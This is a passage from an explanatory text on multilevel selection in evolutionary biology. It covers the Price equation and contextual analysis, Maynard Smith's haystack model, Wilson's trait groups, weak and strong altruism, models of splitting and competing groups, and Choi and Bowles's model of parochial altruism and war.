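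Bourrat shows how to get from this to the change in the trait. One substitutes the fitted equation for w in w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z). The constant has no covariance with z, and neither has the error, because of the way the fit works. The covariance of z with itself is its variance, Var(z), which measures how widely it varies. The covariance of Z with z is Var(Z), since members' differences from their own group's average cancel out. This leaves:

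w̄Δz̄ = β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z)

For the tall animals, β₁ is 1, β₂ is 0 and Var(z) is 0.25, so contextual analysis correctly attributes the whole change to individual selection.

For Wilson's altruists, β₁ is −1.05 and β₂ is 5.05. With Var(z) = 0.25 and Var(Z) = 0.09, the individual part is −0.263 and the group part is +0.455. The sum is again 0.192, but both parts are larger in magnitude than in the Price equation. The Price equation compares the groups' outputs after subtracting the fitness that altruists lose by helping, so some of that loss reduces the between-group part. Contextual analysis counts all of the loss as individual selection.

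Contextual analysis still doesn't completely separate an individual from its group, because the group's average, Z, includes the individual's own trait. In 1985 Leonard Nunney proposed replacing Z with the average of the other members, a method Okasha later called the neighbour approach. In Wilson's example, the two coefficients then become exactly −1 and 5, the cost and benefit of altruism, and the calculation closely resembles Hamilton's rule.

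### Soft selection

Defenders of the Price equation can handle the tall animals with a stricter definition of a group. Under Wilson and Sober's definition, animals that don't affect one another's fitness through their height aren't a group with respect to height, so there is nothing to put into the between-group term. Okasha looked for a case where the two methods disagree even about groups that meet this definition, and found one in soft selection. In soft selection, every group has the same total output, but an individual's success depends on who else is in its group. Trimming Wilson's two groups separately to 100 members each would be soft selection.

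In Okasha's example, 50 animals, some small and some large, live in five groups of ten. The groups have 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 small members. Resources limit each group to 20 offspring, and large animals take more than their share. In the group with one small animal, it leaves no offspring and the nine large ones leave about 2.2 each. In the group with nine small animals, the small ones leave about 1.6 each and the large one leaves 6. Both types leave more offspring when more of their neighbours are small, but small animals leave fewer than large ones in every group, and their share of the whole population falls from 50% to 29%.

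The table shows how each method divides the change in the trait's share, in percentage points.

| Trait | Price: between groups | Price: within groups | Contextual: group | Contextual: individual | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism in Wilson's groups | +3.0 | −1.4 | +3.8 | −2.2 | +1.6 |
| Being tall | +0.9 | +1.5 | 0 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| Being small, under soft selection | 0 | −21 | +14 | −35 | −21 |

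Under soft selection, all groups have the same output, so the group selection term in the Price equation is zero. Soft selection still counts as group selection under contextual analysis, because an animal's fitness depends on its group.

Okasha called the choice between the Price equation and contextual analysis tricky. The Price equation agrees with Lewontin's principle that selection at any level requires differences in fitness at that level, and contextual analysis seems to violate it. On balance, he still preferred contextual analysis in 2004. He argued that if group selection and individual selection are separate influences on fitness, one should measure each while holding the other constant. He also thought anyone who defines groups by their members' effects on one another should look for group selection in those effects. He kept Lewontin's principle for MLS2 but denied that it had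 to hold for MLS1.

Okasha also described a case that counts against his choice. An animal carries two copies of a gene, which can be treated as a group of two. Suppose that animals with two A copies leave 16 gametes (eggs or sperm), those with two B copies leave 8, and those with one of each leave 12, 8 carrying A and 4 carrying B. An A copy then always leaves 8 and a B copy always leaves 4, whichever copy it is paired with. Under contextual analysis, there is no selection between animals, even though some leave twice as many gametes as others. Okasha answered that the analogy is weak, because an animal's fitness isn't just the sum of its genes' fitnesses in the way that a group's fitness is the sum of its members'.

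By the time of his 2006 book, *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, Okasha had changed his mind about soft selection. Bourrat reports that Okasha now thought the Price equation, rather than contextual analysis, gave the right answer in that case. He still preferred contextual analysis in other cases.

Bourrat argues that both methods fail under soft selection. When the between-group part of the Price equation is zero, groups might have no effect, or a benefit of belonging to the group might happen to offset its members' losses in fitness.

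Bourrat objects to contextual analysis with an example of two groups that have the same average trait but different mixtures of three types. One type leaves 4 offspring per member in the first group and 5 in the second. Neither the individual's trait nor the group's average differs, so contextual analysis can't explain the difference in fitness. The objection doesn't apply to Okasha's example, because with only two types and groups of equal size, the average determines the mixture.

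Bourrat's alternative adds a factor that can raise or lower the fitness of everyone in a group. This allows for the difference, but the investigator has to work out what the factor is. If it is something about the group's members, such as how varied they are, it can count as part of selection between groups. If it comes from outside the group, such as the local food supply, selection isn't the only cause of the differences in offspring.

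## When do temporary groups let altruism spread?

Altruism spread in Wilson's two groups of 100 because one group started with 20% altruists and the other with 80%. In nature, some process has to create such differences and recreate them each time the population mixes. Biologists have studied this with models of temporary groups, whose members live together for a while and then disperse to form new groups. Altruism almost never spread in the first of these, Maynard Smith's haystack model.

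### Mice in haystacks

In *Group Selection and Kin Selection* (1964), Maynard Smith imagined a species of mouse that lives only in haystacks. A gene with two forms makes some mice docile and others aggressive. In Prosocial World's retelling, the population goes through a cycle with four stages.

1. Founding. A single fertilised female settles in each haystack. The haystack therefore starts with four copies of the gene, two from her and two from her mate.
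2. Isolated breeding. Her descendants breed among themselves for several generations. Aggressive mice outcompete docile ones, but their aggression slows the growth of the whole group.
3. Dispersal. All the mice leave their haystacks.
4. Mixing. Mice from different haystacks mate with one another, and the fertilised females found the next set of haystacks.

Maynard Smith assumed that if even one of the four founding gene copies is aggressive, no docile copies remain by the time the mice disperse. A haystack founded by four docile copies sends out more mice than a haystack with any aggressive founding copies.

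Under this assumption, every haystack is entirely docile or entirely aggressive when the mice leave, so each mouse carries two copies of the same form. The founders are then simply two mice, each docile or aggressive. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, analyses the model this way, as a game between two founders. Suppose a haystack with any aggressive founder yields 20 mice and a docile one yields 20(1 + K). The founders' numbers of descendants are:

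| | Docile partner | Aggressive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Docile founder | 10(1 + K) | 0 |
| Aggressive founder | 20 | 10 |

If a share x of the population is docile and founders pair at random, a docile founder has 10(1 + K)x descendants on average. An aggressive founder has 20x + 10(1 − x), or 10 + 10x. Docility spreads when the first number is larger, that is, when Kx > 1.

K must therefore be greater than 1, so a docile haystack has to yield more than twice as many mice as the others. Even then, docility spreads only if docile mice already make up more than 1/K of the population. If docile haystacks yield three times as many mice (K = 2), that threshold is one half. A new docile mutation, for which x is close to zero, always disappears.

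Maynard Smith thought group selection needed three conditions. Groups must be isolated for a time, one or a few founders must start each group, and a group that exhausts its food must not immediately invade its neighbours' supply. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* (2012), a post on an ecology history blog, takes this as a sign that he was trying to favour group selection, since the haystacks in his model meet all three conditions. But he required isolation because he assumed that mixed groups lose all their restrained members, and that assumption decides the result.

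### When altruists decline without vanishing

In 1987, Wilson revised the model by replacing docility with altruism in Hamilton's sense, so that the cost c and the benefit b determine how fast altruists decline within a haystack and how much faster a haystack with altruists grows. In a retrospective for Prosocial World, he gives the example of a haystack founded by one altruistic and three selfish copies of the gene. The altruistic share might fall from 25% to 8% over ten generations instead of to zero, but the haystack might produce 40% more mice than an entirely selfish one.

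With these figures, a rare altruistic gene wouldn't spread. If an entirely selfish haystack has an output of 1, each of its four founding copies contributes 0.25. The altruistic copy in the mixed haystack contributes 8% of 1.4, or 0.11, so altruism would lose more than half its share of the population in one cycle. To maintain its share, altruism would have to make up about 18% of the mixed haystack's output. However, Wilson reports that altruism can evolve from a low frequency with reasonable values of b and c.

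In *A Mathematical Model for Altruism in Haystacks*, Taylor and Wilson (1988) worked out how large b must be relative to c for altruism to spread. They used Hamilton's condition, bR > c, and calculated the relatedness R of two mice in the same haystack. To keep the calculation manageable, they considered only altruism in the last generation before dispersal, where b and c are changes in a mouse's chance of founding a new haystack.

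If the founder's own offspring disperse and mate with mice from elsewhere, R is 1/2, as for any full siblings. If instead N of these offspring breed among themselves and their young disperse, R is (2N + 1)/4N. For N = 5 this is 0.55, so altruism spreads if the benefit is more than about 1.8 times the cost. R is higher if some females mate inside the haystack before leaving. If half do, R is 0.71 and the benefit only has to be 1.4 times the cost. In Wilson's simulations, altruism became much more common at about the same ratios.

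R grows because chance leaves some of the founders' four gene copies with many descendants and others with none. The process is called genetic drift, and it makes the members of a small group more and more alike. Taylor and Wilson calculated R for haystacks that keep a constant number of breeding mice and whose females all mate after dispersal:

| Generations in the haystack | 1 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
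|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R with 20 breeding mice | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| R with 50 breeding mice | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

Time alone doesn't raise R much if the group keeps growing. When a haystack's first generation has six mice and the population triples every generation, R stays at about 0.56.

The table assumes that b and c are so small that drift changes a haystack faster than selection does. When the cost is large, selfish mice eliminate the altruists in mixed haystacks before drift can make many haystacks uniform. Maynard Smith's model is the extreme case of this strong selection within groups, and its pessimistic result doesn't carry over to weaker selection.

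Limited space can also stop altruism from spreading. If every haystack fills to the same maximum, altruism early in a haystack's life changes which mice disperse but not how many. Other mice in the haystack then lose whatever one mouse gains from an altruist, as under soft selection. Taylor and Wilson conclude that altruism could hardly spread then unless the group was completely inbred.

### The condition for trait groups

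In Maynard Smith's model, docility depends on haystacks that contain no aggressive mice. *A theory of group selection* (Wilson, 1975) showed that altruism can spread without such uniform groups. The paper starts from the fact that most organisms disperse at only one stage of life. A caterpillar, for example, stays on one or a few plants, while the butterfly ranges over whole fields. The caterpillars on a plant compete with each other and face the same predators, so they form a trait group within a much larger breeding population.

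Suppose that individuals of type A have a trait and those of type B lack it. Each A changes its own fitness by f_d and the fitness of every other member of its group by f_r. All groups have N members, and the share of As in group i is pᵢ. An A receives the effects of the other Npᵢ − 1 As, while a B receives the effects of all Npᵢ. Their changes in fitness are:

- A: f_d + (Npᵢ − 1)f_r
- B: Npᵢf_r

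Within any one group, As do better than Bs only if f_d > f_r. Which type spreads in the whole population depends on each type's average fitness across individuals in all groups.

1. Let p_A be the average share of As in the group of an A, and p_B the average share of As in the group of a B. The trait spreads if f_d + (Np_A − 1)f_r > Np_Bf_r.
2. Rearranging gives f_d > f_r[1 − N(p_A − p_B)].
3. Let p be the share of As in the whole population and V the variance of pᵢ between groups. Groups with many As count for more in an average over As, so p_A = p + V/p. By the same reasoning, p_B = p − V/(1 − p).
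4. The difference p_A − p_B is therefore V/[p(1 − p)]. Call it F.

The condition for the trait to spread is then:

f_d > f_r(1 − NF)

F measures how much the groups differ. It is 0 if they all have the same share of As and 1 if each contains only one type. The table gives the condition for groups of ten in a population that is half A.

| How the groups form | Other As in the group of an A | As in the group of a B | Condition |
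|---|---|---|---|
| Identical groups, F = 0 | 4 | 5 | f_d > f_r |
| Random groups, F = 1/10 | 4.5 | 4.5 | f_d > 0 |
| Fully sorted groups, F = 1 | 9 | 0 | f_d > −9f_r |

Suppose the trait gives each of the other nine members one more offspring, so f_r = 1. In identical groups, an A has one fewer helper than a B because it isn't its own neighbour, so it must gain more than one offspring from its own action to do better than a B. In random groups, both types have 4.5 helpers on average, so an A does better if it gains anything from its own action. In fully sorted groups, an A has nine helpers and a B has none, so an A can give up fewer than nine offspring and still do better.

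In random groups, the condition for altruism to spread doesn't depend on N or on how common the trait is, because the share of As varies between groups only by chance. Its variance is p(1 − p)/N, so NF is always 1. In fully sorted groups of any size, the condition is f_d > −(N − 1)f_r.

The two groups of 100 differed far more than randomly formed groups would. V was 0.09 and p(1 − p) was 0.25, so NF was 36, compared with 1 for random groups. Each altruist in the example loses one offspring and gives every other member of its group 5/99 of an offspring, so altruism spreads only if NF is above about 21. If the 200 individuals had formed groups at random, both groups would probably have had between 40% and 60% altruists, and altruism would have declined.

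### Weak and strong altruism

Bergstrom reports that Wilson distinguished weak altruism from strong altruism. A weak altruist gains from its own action, but less than each of its neighbours does (f_d is between 0 and f_r), while a strong altruist loses by it (f_d is below 0).

The public goods game can involve either weak or strong altruism. In a group of five where each player can contribute 1 unit, multiplying the pool by 6 makes contributing weakly altruistic, because the contributor gains 0.2 and each of the others gains 1.2. Multiplying it by 3 makes contributing strongly altruistic, because the contributor loses 0.4 and each of the others gains 0.6. If half the population contributes and groups form at random, every player has on average two contributors among its four neighbours.

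| | Average payoff of a contributor | Average payoff of a free-rider |
|---|---|---|
| Weak altruism (pool multiplied by 6) | 0.2 + 2.4 = 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Strong altruism (pool multiplied by 3) | −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8 | 1.2 |

In both games, a free-rider earns 1 more than a contributor in the same group. When groups form at random, contributors and free-riders get the same help from others on average, so their average payoffs differ only because of how contributing affects the contributor's own payoff. Contributing raises that payoff for weak altruists and lowers it for strong ones.

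The result also holds when payoffs aren't proportional to the number of contributors. Bergstrom calls it the "Iron Rule of Selfishness" and proves it as follows. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting (here, free-riding) whatever its partners do. Under random grouping, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet any given set of partners, so defectors have more offspring on average and cooperation disappears.

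Strong altruism can therefore spread in groups that last one generation only if the groups differ more than they would by chance. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, derive a condition equivalent to Wilson's for altruism whose total benefit b is shared among the other group members. When every possible mixture of altruists and selfish members is equally common, altruism spreads in groups of any size if b is more than three times c. They don't explain how such groups might form.

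Altruism can spread when temporary groups contain siblings. Wilson considered insects in which randomly grouped females each lay e eggs. The larvae mix freely and don't recognise their siblings, but each has e − 1 siblings of its own type in the group. NF is therefore e, and the condition becomes f_d > f_r(1 − e). With five eggs per female, altruism can spread even if a larva gives up almost four times the fitness that each other larva gains.

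An altruistic larva also helps the young of other females in its group. If ten females lay five eggs each in the same place, the larva helps 49 others, and for altruism to spread, the fitness it loses must be less than 4/49, or about 8%, of the total fitness the others gain. If only one female lays there, the larva can lose almost as much fitness as the others gain in total. Wade, in *Kin selection*, used Wilson's fitness function to compare single-family groups with groups of several families, and found that mixing families severely restricts the evolution of altruism.

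### Groups that last longer than a generation

Randomly formed groups can favour strong altruism if they stay together for more than one generation. Suppose founders pair at random and reproduce asexually, with the same numbers as in Wilson's two groups (10 offspring without altruism, c = 1 and b = 5). The table shows how many descendants each founder has.

| Founder | Partner | After one generation | After two generations |
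|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Altruist | 14 | 196 |
| Selfish | Altruist | 15 | 179 |
| Altruist | Selfish | 9 | 97 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 10 | 100 |

After one generation, a selfish founder has more descendants than an altruist with the same kind of partner. If half the founders are altruists, the altruists' share of the population falls to 47.9%. After two generations, an altruist with an altruistic partner has more descendants than a selfish founder with one, and the altruists' share of the population has risen to 51.2%, even though altruists lost share within every mixed group in both generations.

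The rule about random groups still holds, because over two generations the founders' game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Like the haystack model with K above 1, it is what Bergstrom calls a stag hunt, in which the better strategy depends on the partner's. In the two-generation example, altruism spreads only if more than about 17% of founders are altruists. This shows how temporary groups can preserve altruism, but not how it first became common.

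Bergstrom describes a more general model by Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel (1976), in which groups of any size form at random. If the groups are short-lived, cooperation takes over only if it increases the cooperator's own fitness. If they last long enough, a population made up entirely of cooperators is stable, and so is one made up entirely of defectors. A defector that joins a group of cooperators gains at first, but its descendants eventually replace the cooperators and then multiply more slowly than cooperators in groups without defectors. Bergstrom adds that members of an old group tend to share ancestors, so they no longer meet at random even if the founders did.

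The spread of altruism in long-lived groups of this kind depends on some groups having no free-riders, and mutation makes that unlikely. Cooper and Wallace therefore simulated 100 random groups in a population that started with half altruists, and gave each individual a 1% chance of changing type each generation. The altruists' share fell at first in every run. In some runs it then rose above one half before falling towards extinction.

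In those runs, altruism could survive if the groups dispersed between the recovery and the second fall. Before then, groups with many altruists hadn't yet outgrown the others, and afterwards selfish members had already taken over those groups. Smaller founding groups and a higher ratio of benefit to cost lengthened the favourable period. When Cooper and Wallace repeated the dispersal many times, altruists and selfish individuals could coexist indefinitely.

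### Is weak altruism only self-interest?

The biologist Alan Grafen objected in 1984 that weak altruists aren't altruists, since they increase their own number of offspring. He preferred to call their behaviour "a self-interested refusal to be spiteful". In the public goods game with the pool multiplied by 6, contributing fits this description because a player who stops gives up 0.2 and deprives each of four others of 1.2.

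Wilson answers that selection within a group depends on how an individual does compared with its neighbours. The contributor has 0.2 more than it would have as a free-rider, but 1 less than the free-riders around it, so its type declines in the group. Weak altruists do better on average over all groups, but so does any type that spreads, and in 1989 Wilson called it "cheap individualism" to treat this average as proof of individual selection. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (Wilson, 2017) applies the comparison with neighbours to a public good that an individual can provide without lowering its own fitness. Provider and neighbours benefit equally, so the trait is neutral within the group and can spread only through differences between groups.

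Grafen and Wilson agree about which traits spread. Wilson is right that groups are part of the explanation, because weak altruists would decline if the groups were identical, or if the whole population were one group with the same f_d and f_r. But Grafen is right that weak altruism doesn't solve the original puzzle of why an animal would have fewer offspring so that others could have more.

Wilson largely conceded this in his 1976 thesis. He wrote that trait groups allow "the routine evolution of weak altruism", but that at its strongest his theory becomes conceptually identical to kin selection. He also thought the emphasis on altruism was a mistake. For him the main question was whether populations maximise their collective fitness, and it was secondary whether they do so by selfish or altruistic means. In 1979 he suggested that many traits that benefit groups, perhaps most, are weakly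 altruistic, including population regulation and defence against predators. The model can't establish this, because it would require measuring how such behaviour affects the actor and its neighbours.

### Are trait groups real groups?

Wynne-Edwards wrote about local populations that last for generations, but a trait group may last for only part of a lifetime. Critics could therefore accept Wilson's model and deny that it had anything to do with group selection. Wilson replied in 1989 that long-lasting, isolated populations were only the kind of group that the first models happened to describe. The same reasoning applies to parasites in one host, caterpillars on one leaf or a coalition of baboons within a troop. Biologists who studied such groups could believe they weren't invoking group selection, even though their models were smaller-scale versions of the older ones.

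Wilson also compared the pairs of players in evolutionary game theory with the two copies of a gene in an animal. The members of each pair come together, affect each other's success and separate again before the next generation. If trait groups were too short-lived for selection to act between them, the same would be true of animals' combinations of genes, yet biologists readily speak of selection between animals.

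This is a good reason to count trait groups as groups, but it does little to support Wynne-Edwards. Wilson himself called Wynne-Edwards's account of how restraint could evolve "vague and unconvincing", and in 1975 he noted a consensus that the small, isolated groups with high extinction rates that the older models required were rare in nature. A trait group contributes individuals to a common pool and then ceases to exist, so the model can't show what happens when groups persist and produce new groups by splitting.

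## What changes when groups split and compete as wholes?

Unlike a trait group, a group that grows and splits passes its mixture of types on to its daughter groups. A group made up only of altruists splits into groups of altruists, and a difference between groups can last for many generations. But free-riders in a mixed group also have many generations to take over.

### A model of splitting groups

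Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak modelled this race in *Evolution of Cooperation by Multilevel Selection* (2006). Their population has m groups of at most n members. Members of a group interact in pairs, in which a cooperator lowers its own payoff by c to raise its partner's by b, and a defector does neither. Each step goes as follows.

1. Birth. The model picks one individual from the whole population to reproduce, with a probability proportional to its fitness, which depends on its average payoff within its group. The offspring has its parent's type and joins its parent's group.
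2. Size check. If the group still has room, the step ends.
3. Split or death. A full group splits with probability q. Its members go at random to two daughter groups, and the model removes a random group to keep the number at m. With probability 1 − q, the group stays whole and a random member dies.

Cooperative groups split more often because their members earn more and so reproduce faster, not because any rule rewards the groups directly. Since groups produce daughter groups, this is multilevel selection 2, though some biologists regard the model as kin selection.

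Cooperation counts as favoured if a single cooperator among defectors has a greater chance of taking over the population than the 1/nm it would have without selection. If groups rarely split, a mixed group nearly always becomes uniform before it splits, so the cooperator's descendants have to take over their own group first and then the others.

When selection is weak, fitness is 1 + w × payoff, where w is small. In a population of fixed size N, a single individual whose fitness is higher than everyone else's by s takes over with probability of about (1/N)[1 + (N − 1)s/2]. Applying this formula at each level gives the condition.

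1. Taking over the group. A defector earns c + b/(n − 1) more than a cooperator in the same group. (The term with b arises because a cooperator can't be its own partner.) The cooperator's chance is therefore (1/n)[1 − w(b + (n − 1)c)/2].
2. Taking over the population. Members of a cooperative group earn b − c each and members of a defecting group earn nothing. The cooperative group's chance is (1/m)[1 + w(m − 1)(b − c)/2].
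3. Combining the two. For small w, the product of these chances exceeds 1/nm if (m − 1)(b − c) > b + (n − 1)c. This rearranges to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

With many groups, the condition is approximately:

b/c > 1 + n/m

Small groups help cooperation spread because a cooperator has fewer defectors to displace before its whole group cooperates. Having many groups also helps because cooperative groups then have more rounds of replacement in which to benefit from their advantage.

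"Favoured" is a weak term here. With ten groups of ten, b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, a lone cooperator's descendants take over its group with probability 0.094, and that group then takes over the population with probability 0.109. The overall probability of takeover is 0.01025, compared with 0.01 without selection, so the cooperator's descendants still die out almost 99% of the time.

If individuals also move between groups at rate λ, the condition becomes b/c > 1 + n/m + λ/q. The added term, λ/q, is the average number of migrants a group sends out between splits. The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation when groups have ten members.

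| Migrants per group between splits (λ/q) | 10 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.1 |

(For ten groups without migration, the formula with m − 2 gives 2.25 rather than 2.)

The same probabilities determine the size of the migration term. A defector that enters a cooperative group is more likely to take it over than a cooperator that enters a defecting group, and in large groups the difference is about wc. Each migrant therefore reduces cooperation by about wc, while each split increases it by w(b − c). With λ/q migrants per split, gains and losses balance when b − c = (λ/q)c. Adding more groups doesn't remove the loss from migration, so even in a very large population b/c has to exceed 1 + λ/q for cooperation to gain more than it loses.

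### Migration when behaviour depends on the group

Migration undermines cooperation less if cooperators stop cooperating in groups where few others do. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, studied large populations in which groups produce new groups in proportion to their members' average fitness, and a fraction of individuals then migrates at random. Each group plays a public goods game several times per generation. Altruists contribute in the first round, and in later rounds only if at least a fraction c/b of the group's members contributed in the previous round. Each altruist would still have more offspring if it never contributed.

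Altruists lose fitness only once when their group has few of them, but benefit from one another in every round when it has many. Altruists can be rare in the whole population and still make up much of one group, because many of its members may share a recent ancestor.

For large groups, weak selection and a benefit three times the cost, the equation that Schonmann and colleagues derived gives the following limits.

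| Rounds per generation | Relatedness that rare altruists need to spread | Migrants per group per generation at that relatedness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 6.4 |

Hundreds of rounds are plausible for animals that hunt or share food together for years. The result doesn't help unconditional altruists, who keep cooperating even when their group is full of free-riders.

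### Competition between neighbours

When a group splits in Traulsen and Nowak's model, any other group may disappear. In nature, a growing group is more likely to displace its neighbours. If the growing group is cooperative, its neighbours may be too, because they share its ancestry or exchange members with it. Akdeniz and van Veelen's *The cancellation effect at the group level* compares the two cases in a model of groups arranged in a ring. At each step, an individual reproduces within its group, a whole group copies itself, or two members of neighbouring groups swap places. Defectors reproduce faster within groups, and groups with more cooperators copy themselves more often. The copy replaces a neighbouring group under local competition and can replace any group under global competition.

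Let R be the relatedness between members of the same group and R₁ the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. With many groups, cooperation is favoured if:

- global competition: b/c > k(1 − R)/[1 + (n − 1)R]
- local competition: b/c > k(1 − R)/[1 + (n − 1)R − nR₁]

Here k depends on the size of the groups and on how often individuals reproduce compared with groups. If n is 10, R is 0.2 and R₁ is 0.1, the denominators are 2.8 and 1.8, so local competition raises the required ratio of benefit to cost by more than half. In the model, local competition also raises R somewhat, which offsets part of this increase. Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that the higher R never offsets the whole increase if there are more than three groups.

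The two thresholds converge when migration is very rare or so frequent that the population is thoroughly mixed between births. At intermediate rates, the gap can be large. Field researchers often measure how much groups differ genetically and use that to calculate how large a benefit altruism must provide to evolve. This calculation assumes global competition, so it underestimates the required benefit where groups compete mainly with their neighbours.

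The kind of competition between groups also matters. In the models so far, a cooperative group does well because its own members are productive. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), groups instead play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. If any group can meet any other, cooperation disappears even without selection inside groups, because the less cooperative group always earns more.

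### Does strong competition produce the best group?

Daniel Cooney and others have asked how strong competition between groups must be, using models with so many large groups that chance plays no part. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, follow the distribution of groups by their share of cooperators. Selection within groups lowers every mixed group's share, while competition among groups replaces those with low average payoffs by exact copies of those with high ones. Let S be the strength of competition among groups relative to selection within them. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation survives if S is greater than:

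S* = θ × (a defector's advantage in a cooperative group) / (payoff of an all-cooperator group − payoff of an all-defector group)

θ measures how scarce nearly all-cooperator groups are at the start. It is 1 if every mixture is equally common, and higher if groups with few defectors are rarer. When a cooperator pays c to give b, S* is θc/(b − c), so the condition S > S* can also be written b/c > 1 + θ/S. This has the same form as Traulsen and Nowak's condition, with θ/S in place of n/m. There is no such threshold in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the better reply to enough cooperators. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (Cooney, 2019) found that any amount of competition between groups lets cooperation take over in that game.

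Above the threshold, the population's average payoff settles at the average payoff in an all-cooperator group minus θ/S times the defector's advantage. If b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, an all-cooperator group earns 2 per member. The population's average is 0 at S = 0.5, 1 at S = 1 and 1.8 at S = 5. It approaches 2 as S grows but can't exceed it.

This limit matters when a mixed group would do better than a uniform one. For example, once enough lions have surrounded the prey, another hunter uses energy but adds little. Boza and Számadó (2010), in *Beneficial laggards*, simulated groups of five that needed a certain number of contributors. When neighbouring groups competed but individuals did not, the average number of contributors settled at exactly that number.

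Selection within groups can prevent this outcome no matter how strong competition between groups is. Suppose that b = 3 and c = 1, but when two cooperators meet, each earns 1.5 less than it otherwise would. The average payoff in a group with a share x of cooperators is then 2x − 1.5x². It peaks at 0.67 when two-thirds cooperate and is 0.5 when all do. As S grows without limit, the population's average payoff approaches 0.5 and its groups concentrate at one-third cooperators, half the share that maximizes a group's payoff. Cooney and colleagues call this the shadow of lower-level selection.

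The payoff of an all-cooperator group limits the growth of the whole population because copies are exact and a mixed group's share of cooperators only falls. Every line of mixed groups therefore passes through the best mixture and continues towards defection. The lines that last longest began closest to full cooperation and have spent most of their history near it. Reducing the temptation to defect lowers the threshold S* but doesn't raise the limit on growth, according to *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021). Simulations in *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection* (2024) suggest that the limit also holds when groups compete in pairs, though the formula for that case is still a conjecture.

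A similar problem arises when cooperation is a matter of degree. In another version of the model, a player who makes effort e earns 4f − ef when their partner makes effort f, so a group whose members all make the same effort does best when that effort is 2. If defectors make no effort and S equals θ, cooperators with an effort of 2 are exactly at the threshold for survival, and the population earns nothing. Cooperators with an effort of 1 persist, and the population earns 2 on average. Less demanding cooperation therefore gives a better result unless competition between groups is very strong.

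Competition between groups can also change which arrangements inside a group favour cooperation. In a single group where members interact only with k fixed neighbours, and the neighbours of a member that dies compete to fill its place, cooperation requires b/c > k, so having fewer neighbours favours cooperation. When groups also compete, a small k can be a disadvantage. For example, when S is five times θ, cooperation needs a b/c ratio of 1.26 if each member has three neighbours, but only 1.2 if everyone in the group interacts.

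### When fast-breeding cheaters help cooperators

The models of Traulsen and Nowak, Cooney, and Akdeniz and van Veelen keep the number of groups fixed, so the population can't die out. In *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, Babajanyan, Wolf and colleagues (2026) let the number change. A group splits when it is full. At each step there is a fixed probability that one group dies, however many groups there are, so each group is safer in a larger population. Social individuals make their own group less likely to be the one that dies, and asocial individuals reproduce up to four times as fast as social ones.

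A population of groups grows only if more than half of the daughter groups survive to split again. If groups split at ten members and the probability of a death per step is 0.7, an entirely social population needs about 44 groups to grow. An entirely asocial population that reproduces four times as fast needs about 11. A population of 20 social groups would therefore tend to die out. If half of the 20 groups are asocial, the asocial groups can multiply until the population is large enough for social groups to survive. The social groups then replace them, because deaths occur mainly in asocial groups.

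The replacement of asocial groups by social ones can also destroy the population. In one set of simulations, the environment had room for only 45 groups, but social groups needed about 75 to persist. The social groups displaced the asocial ones and then died out.

Social groups need cheaters to persist only if the social trait shifts deaths from one group to another. When the trait reduced the total number of deaths instead, social groups could persist without them. "Cheaters" is also a loose term for the asocial individuals. They reproduce faster whether or not cooperators are nearby, and in many of the simulations each group contained only one type, so they had no cooperators in their own group to exploit. Cooperators benefited from the larger population, which another fast-growing type could also have supplied.

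Babajanyan and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated biofilm, a layer of bacteria in which only exposed cells die. Social cells produce a sticky material that holds their neighbours in place, but they divide a fifth as fast as asocial cells. A single social cell founded a lasting biofilm in 19 of 100 trials, compared with 72 for an asocial cell. But when a social mutant arose in an established asocial biofilm, its descendants took over in 99 of 100 trials.

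### Altruism and war

In human societies, one group can also replace another by killing its members. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulates this with 20 groups of 26 people, meant to resemble human life before about 7,000 years ago. In the model, one gene determines whether a person is altruistic, and another determines whether they are tolerant of other groups or parochial, meaning hostile to them. Only parochial altruists fight, because parochials who aren't altruists won't risk death for their group.

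Each altruist gives up 0.01 of payoff to produce 0.02, which the whole group shares. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant member of the other group, up to 0.026. Altruism and parochialism therefore both lower a person's payoff relative to others in the group. Groups stay the same size unless they conquer territory, so a productive group doesn't send out more offspring.

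Each generation, every group meets another. The probability of hostility is 1 minus the product of the two groups' shares of tolerant members, so two groups that are each 80% tolerant are hostile 36% of the time. A hostile meeting leads to war with probability D, the difference between the groups' shares of fighters. In a war, 14% of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger side wins, a fraction 2.5D of the losing group's survivors die too, which is 75% when D is 0.3. The winners' offspring replace them.

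The simulated population spends most of its time near one of two states. In the peaceful state, about 15% of people are altruists and about 15% are parochial. In the warlike state, both figures are about 85%, three-quarters of meetings are hostile, and 3.6% of the population dies in war each generation. Choi and Bowles cite archaeological and ethnographic evidence for a death rate more than three times as high. Neither trait could spread alone. Parochial people give up the gains from peace, and without altruists they win no wars. Altruists who aren't parochial make sacrifices for others but don't conquer other groups.

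Fighters do well as a type because most of the wars they win are against groups with fewer fighters. But larger groups and more migration make groups more alike, so wars become rarer and parochial altruists less common.

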